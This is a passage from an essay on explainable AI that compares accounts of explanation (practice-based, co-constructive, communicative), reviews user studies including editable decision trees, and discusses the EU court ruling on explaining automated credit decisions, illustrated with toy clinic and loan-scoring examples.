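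This answer is even better than Pafla and colleagues point out. The two findings add up to 2, which was enough for the decision without the patient's age. Age can never change a decision under this rule. A patient who lacks one or both findings scores at most 1.5. A patient with both scores at least 2, unless there is a clear non-cardiac cause, which limits the score to 1.5. A doctor who told an elderly patient that her age had helped her onto the fast track would therefore be wrong, even though age added half a point to her score.

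Anyone at the clinic could work this out on paper, which supports the practice account, because people can find the rule's flaws. They could also use the rule for years without noticing, though. A visible rule gives people the chance to understand it, but someone still has to test it.

The staff also need to know things that the rule leaves out. The rule gives 1.5 for this patient whether her troponin is normal or the laboratory hasn't tested it yet. Priya knows that in this case 1.5 means the test hasn't been done, and that she has to check again when the result comes in.

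### The chatbot that says it depends

The clinic later adds an assistant based on a language model. The staff paste in the same information, and the assistant recommends the fast track, citing the patient's age and ECG and treating the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what would change the recommendation. The assistant replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG might. She asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, from elevated to normal. It answers that this "depends on the overall picture", but it would still lean towards the fast track.

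Dana wanted to know how one change would affect the decision, and Pafla and colleagues object that she got more talk instead. When Priya updates the troponin field, the recommendation and the stated reasons both change, but the staff can't check these changes against a fixed set of factors. The assistant uses the clinic's vocabulary, but that vocabulary doesn't constrain its answers.

The assistant's last answer does, however, imply that the patient would stay on the fast track with normal troponin, and Dana could test this by pasting in the record with that one change. If the assistant predicted the effects of such changes correctly nearly every time, its answers would be useful to her. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot can happen to describe such a dependency correctly, but they object that nothing guarantees it. The rule and the chatbot therefore differ largely in how reliable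 they are and how much work it takes to check them. Four yes-or-no items allow only 16 kinds of patient, so the staff can check the rule completely, but nobody can list every record that someone might paste into a chat window.

The criterion measures how well people can understand and work with a system, not how good its decisions are. The clinic's rule would ignore a patient's grey face and heavy sweating, which a language model could take into account if Priya mentioned them. Pafla and colleagues say they are not ranking linear rules above language models. They think large models could meet the criterion if designers added things that users can inspect and edit, such as records of the tools a model has used. In one such design, the assistant would fill in the four fields from the patient's notes, and the rule would determine the decision. The staff could then correct a wrong field and know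 exactly what decision would result.

Getting used to a system is not enough to meet the criterion. In *Matters of Explanation*, Klumbytė and Draude also reject the assumption that explainability is a property of a system alone, and they look for understanding that comes through touch and feeling. One of their examples is an artwork by Mika Satomi made of old stuffed animals with touch sensors inside. A machine learning program turns each squeeze or stroke into a sound like a human vowel. Klumbytė developed a feel for the instrument by playing it and began to notice patterns, but sometimes couldn't reproduce them. Dana may well develop a similar feel for the chatbot. By Pafla and colleagues' standard, neither system would be explainable until the same action reliably had the same effect.

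### Building an explanation with the listener

Priya and Dana already share a vocabulary and know what they need from each other, but a refused loan applicant may not know what to ask. In 2021, Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues, who included linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists, argued that explainable AI had neglected the listener's part in an explanation. In their view, adjusting an explanation beforehand to the listener's job or education isn't enough, because what she needs to understand often becomes clear only during the conversation.

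For example, an applicant might ask why the bank refused her and then discover that she doesn't know what the bank counts as debt. The loan officer notices this from a puzzled question and works through the calculation again with her car loan included. Rohlfing and colleagues call the officer's noticing "monitoring", which means keeping track of what the listener has understood. They call the second explanation "scaffolding", a term from research on how adults help children with tasks they can't yet manage alone. They call the whole process "co-construction", since both people contribute to it, with the applicant's questions determining what the officer explains next.

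There is good evidence that monitoring matters between people. In a 2004 experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But the person giving instructions knew what the finished model looked like, whereas a loan officer may have a wrong idea of how the network works. In that case, monitoring will only help him pass on the wrong idea more effectively.

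### Explanation without transparency

*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) takes a sociological approach and is less concerned with teaching. It starts from Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts never pass from one person to another. Each person makes sense of what the other says in their own way, without access to the other's mind. People therefore explain themselves without revealing their thoughts, let alone the activity of their neurons. They put what they said or did in different terms so that the other person can make sense of it and carry on.

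Esposito thinks machines should do the same. An explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or ask for more, even if the system stays opaque. On this view, developers don't have to choose between powerful models and explainable ones, because the explanation comes after the model has run and doesn't interfere with it. She also accepts that the information in such explanations may, and usually will, differ from the information the machine used.

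Like Zerilli, Esposito thinks we ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli also wants explanations to predict new decisions, whereas Esposito requires only that the communication work. She acknowledges that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the system's results well.

The three views judge a false explanation differently. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, who has an income of 5 and a debt of 3, that a customer's debt must not exceed half their income. The small lending network contains no such rule. It subtracts debt from income, then subtracts twice any debt above 2.

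The explanation meets Esposito's standard as soon as the applicant can respond to it, perhaps by disputing a debt on her file. Rohlfing and colleagues would also want the officer to check whether she has understood, and to try again if she hasn't. Pafla and colleagues would want to see whether acting on the explanation has the expected effect. Suppose she pays off 0.5, which reduces her debt to exactly half her income. Then h1 is 2.5 and h2 is 0.5, so her score is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and she gets the loan.

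The false explanation has passed all three tests so far, but only the third could have exposed it, because the other two don't depend on what the network does. The views also differ on what a machine should contribute. Esposito wants machines that communicate, while Rohlfing and colleagues want machines that adapt to their listeners. A chatbot can do both fluently without telling Dana anything she could hold it accountable for, so Pafla and colleagues put more trust in a field she can change.

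### Do explanations help people decide?

Much of the evidence about explanations concerns how people respond to a display they can't change. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Pafla and colleagues cite several studies in which people switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing a persuasive but misleading explanation. They think this danger is inherent in such explanations, because an explanation of a wrong answer will usually point to whatever in the input seems to support that answer.

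But in another 2025 experiment, by Regina de Brito Duarte and colleagues, explanations helped groups calibrate their judgements about whether mushrooms were edible. This setup is a little closer to the practice account, because people could discuss the explanation with one another.

Conversation with the system itself has had mixed results. Gaole He and colleagues compared an assistant that people could question about an AI system with a dashboard that displayed explanations. People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and overreliance increased when a language model made the conversation more fluent. This should worry anyone who equates the practice account with chatting to a machine. Pafla and colleagues don't equate the two, and they could fairly answer that the people in this study could ask about the system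 but not correct it.

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested the theory of co-construction more directly in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025). Five of them had worked with Rohlfing on the original framework. They asked each participant to spend up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, human sleep or the board game Quarto from a language model. They told the model only to explain the topic to some participants, but for others they also told it to monitor the person's understanding and adapt to it. They analysed results from 277 people.

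The second group rated the model more co-constructive than the first group did (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7) and asked it more questions, but they understood no more. They answered 74.6% of the questions about the topic correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first group. On questions about applying what they had learned, they scored 69.5% and the first group 67.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

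This doesn't refute the theory, because the model was bad at adapting. Fichtel and colleagues looked at 14 conversations in which someone had indicated they didn't understand. The model's next explanations became easier to read, on average, when the topic was sleep or black holes, but about 38% harder by one measure when it was Quarto. So the study mainly shows that one language model, Llama 3.1, couldn't co-construct explanations well when told to. It also shows that people can feel an explainer is working with them without learning any more from it. None of the topics was a decision by an AI system, so the study doesn't show whether co-construction helps people understand such decisions.

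### Letting people rewrite the explanation

In the closest test of the practice account, people could change the system through its explanation. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave 43 people recruited from a university models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each model came with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that approximated how it worked. Fifteen participants could only read the tree. Fourteen could rewrite it, which changed the model to match. The other fourteen could do the same with automatic suggestions, for example about where to put a cut-off. For 20 cases in each task, participants tried to predict the model's output, first without the tree in front of them and then with it.

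Participants who could edit the tree predicted the model's outputs much better than those who could only read it. For house prices, readers correctly predicted 61.6% of outputs without the tree and 61.9% with it, so seeing the explanation hardly helped them. Participants who edited the tree by hand got 82.5% without it and 89.6% with it. For heart disease, readers got 60.5% without the tree and 74.4% with it, while those who edited by hand got 89.2% and 92.8%. Automatic suggestions didn't make people significantly better at predicting the model, but they cut average editing time from about seven minutes to about three and a half.

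The groups are hard to compare because they were not predicting the same model. Readers had to understand a system someone else had built, while the others were predicting one they had partly written. One of the editors said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues had also deliberately trained the original models on data that didn't fit the guidelines they gave to participants, so readers faced a system that conflicted with what they had just learned. These results show that people can bring a model closer to their own thinking and then predict it, but not that editing helps them understand a model that stays the same.

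Editing also made the models less accurate on data like those the original models had learned from. On these data, the readers' unedited models were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for models that people had edited by hand and 69.9% for those edited with suggestions. On data that fitted the guidelines, the unedited models did worst, at 49.5%, compared with 71.4% for models edited by hand and 75.7% for those edited with suggestions. Whether editing made the models better or worse therefore depends on which data are more like the cases they will have to handle.

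The interviews suggest that people also learned something from the model. One participant wondered why the suggestions gave so little weight to age, then came to see that age wasn't a strong factor. Another kept getting suggestions that left age out and decided that maybe they should just follow the AI. The first participant learned something about the problem, but the second may only have learned to give in, and counting correct predictions would not distinguish the two.

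A better test would give everyone the same model with the same hidden fault. One group would get an accurate report of the relevant internal states, and another would get reliable ways to change the inputs and observe the results. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group found the fault, and whether they could agree on what to do about it. Few existing systems would suit this test. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 explainable AI systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that explanations contributed most to understanding when people and systems could adapt to each other. The review also found that developers used this approach the least.

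### Easy to work with, and false

The rule about half of income illustrates the main objection to the practice account. Suppose the bank's other customers all owe either 1 or 3. The network grants a loan to those who owe 1 if their income is at least 2, and to those who owe 3 if it is at least 6. Both thresholds are twice the debt, so the false rule gets all these decisions right. The staff can use it to predict decisions, settle disagreements and notice when someone has mistyped an income. By the criterion of Pafla and colleagues, they have an excellent explanation, but it does not describe how the network reaches its decisions.

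A customer with an income of 10 and a debt of 5 asks whether she qualifies. According to the rule, she does, but her h1 is 5 and her h2 is 3, so her score is 5 − 6 = −1, and the bank refuses her. An engineer who had looked at the network's two neurons could have warned the staff before she applied.

A defender of the practice account can answer that this is an example of breakdown and repair. The rule fails, people notice, and together they find a better one, much as scientists replace their theories. This answer works when failures are visible, but some stay hidden from the people involved. For example, if the software displayed the emergency banner every time, the patients in the clinic queue might never learn that it was favouring the well-insured, and smooth cooperation would even help to conceal the fault.

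A better reply comes from the tradition's own early work. In *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*, published in 1996, five years before Dourish's book on embodied interaction, Dourish, Adler and Smith asked what a machine must reveal about itself so that people can improvise with it. Smith is Brian Cantwell Smith, who named the inscription error.

One of their examples is a program that copies a file to another computer over a network. A progress bar fills up to 40%, and then the program reports that the other computer is unavailable. Most likely none of the file has arrived, because the bar was measuring how much the program had read from the user's own disk. While everything works, the bar is easy to understand and people are happy with it. When the copy fails, they can't tell what has happened or what to do, because the bar didn't measure the part of the process they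 cared about.

Dourish and colleagues propose that systems should provide *accounts* of their own activity, and that these accounts must be causally connected to the activity, so that changing either one changes the other. They contrast such accounts with descriptions that have no such connection to the system's behaviour. An account of the copying program would show how the file passes through a series of stores, from the first disk to the second, and which store the progress bar was measuring.

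Dourish and colleagues distinguish accuracy from precision. They allow an account to be vague and to omit or simplify details, but what it does say must be accurate. For example, a photocopier's account of itself might describe it as handling one page at a time, although several sheets move through it at once. This is acceptable if the machine can put itself into a state that fits the description whenever someone might step in, such as when the paper runs out.

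This gives the practice account a faithfulness requirement that is more useful than requiring faithfulness to everything inside the system. The rule about half of income fails it, because anyone can submit an application with an income of 10 and a debt of 5 and see that the rule predicts the wrong result. "We subtract your debt from your income, and then take off twice the part of your debt above 2" meets the requirement for every applicant whose income exceeds their debt. Applicants can also understand this explanation, and it would still meet the requirement if engineers replaced h2 with four smaller neurons that together compute the same thing, because it doesn't mention the number of neurons.

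Afroogh and colleagues present a dilemma that seems to rule out such a compromise. If a simpler second model is completely faithful to an opaque one, the first model was never really opaque. Otherwise, the second model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge than explain them. But an explanation can be completely faithful about the matters it covers and leave out the rest, as the photocopier's account does. Verification might show that the bank's scores predict defaults well, but a refused applicant wouldn't learn from it which of her debts counted.

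The reply still has two weaknesses. First, programmers who write a copying program can write its account at the same time, but nobody writes the rules that a network learns, so developers have to connect an explanation to the network afterwards or check whether the two are connected. Chen and colleagues partly built this connection by translating people's rules into an equivalent network. But once that network learns from more data, the tree that people see is again only an approximation, and Chen and colleagues warn that an unfaithful tree could lead people to edit attributes that don't matter. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model discusses a result with the user, using a record of how the system produced it. This bases the conversation on something that happened, though the language model can still misreport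 the record. For a large network without a built-in account, researchers may have to intervene on its internal states to find out whether an explanation is accurate.

The second weakness is that, under the practice account, an explanation's accuracy depends on who is allowed to look. The clinic's banner fits everything the patients can observe, and the mismatch appears only when an auditor compares it with the software's records. If an explanation only has to fit what people can observe, a company can make a false one acceptable by letting them observe less. Defenders of the practice account therefore need to say whose access counts. It would be natural to include regulators, auditors and researchers, who also have to check and correct the system. But some of them will need access to its internal states, so the practice account still requires the kind of investigation it was meant to replace.

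### What a court asked for

The same two demands have come up in law. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, which concerned the Austrian phone customer and her automated credit check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court had asked what that phrase requires.

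The judgment holds that the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. So she must be able to follow it, and it must be true of the procedure the company used.

A file of all the network's weights would not be enough, because it would meet only the second condition. Here the court agrees with Esposito, who had already cited European guidance that companies need not disclose a full algorithm. The rule about half of income would meet only the first condition, because it would keep the conversation going but the bank never applied it. Esposito would allow an explanation whose information differs from what the machine used, but this is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied"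 unless the explanation is a simplified description of the same procedure.

The court suggested saying how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could do this by telling the refused loan applicant that a debt of about 2.67, or an income of 6, would have been enough. This comes close to what Dana wanted from the chatbot. The bank could find both figures by running trial applications, without examining any neurons, so the judgment doesn't always require an explanation of the model's internal states. But the figures have to come from the model that made the decision. If the bank took them from a surrogate, somebody would have to check that the surrogate agreed with the model for this applicant.

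The customer often can't make that check herself. Companies may regard their scoring methods as trade secrets, and the court did not order them to give her everything. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. The customer can judge whether the explanation is clear and helps her, but she may have to rely on the authority or the court to compare it with the procedure the company applied.
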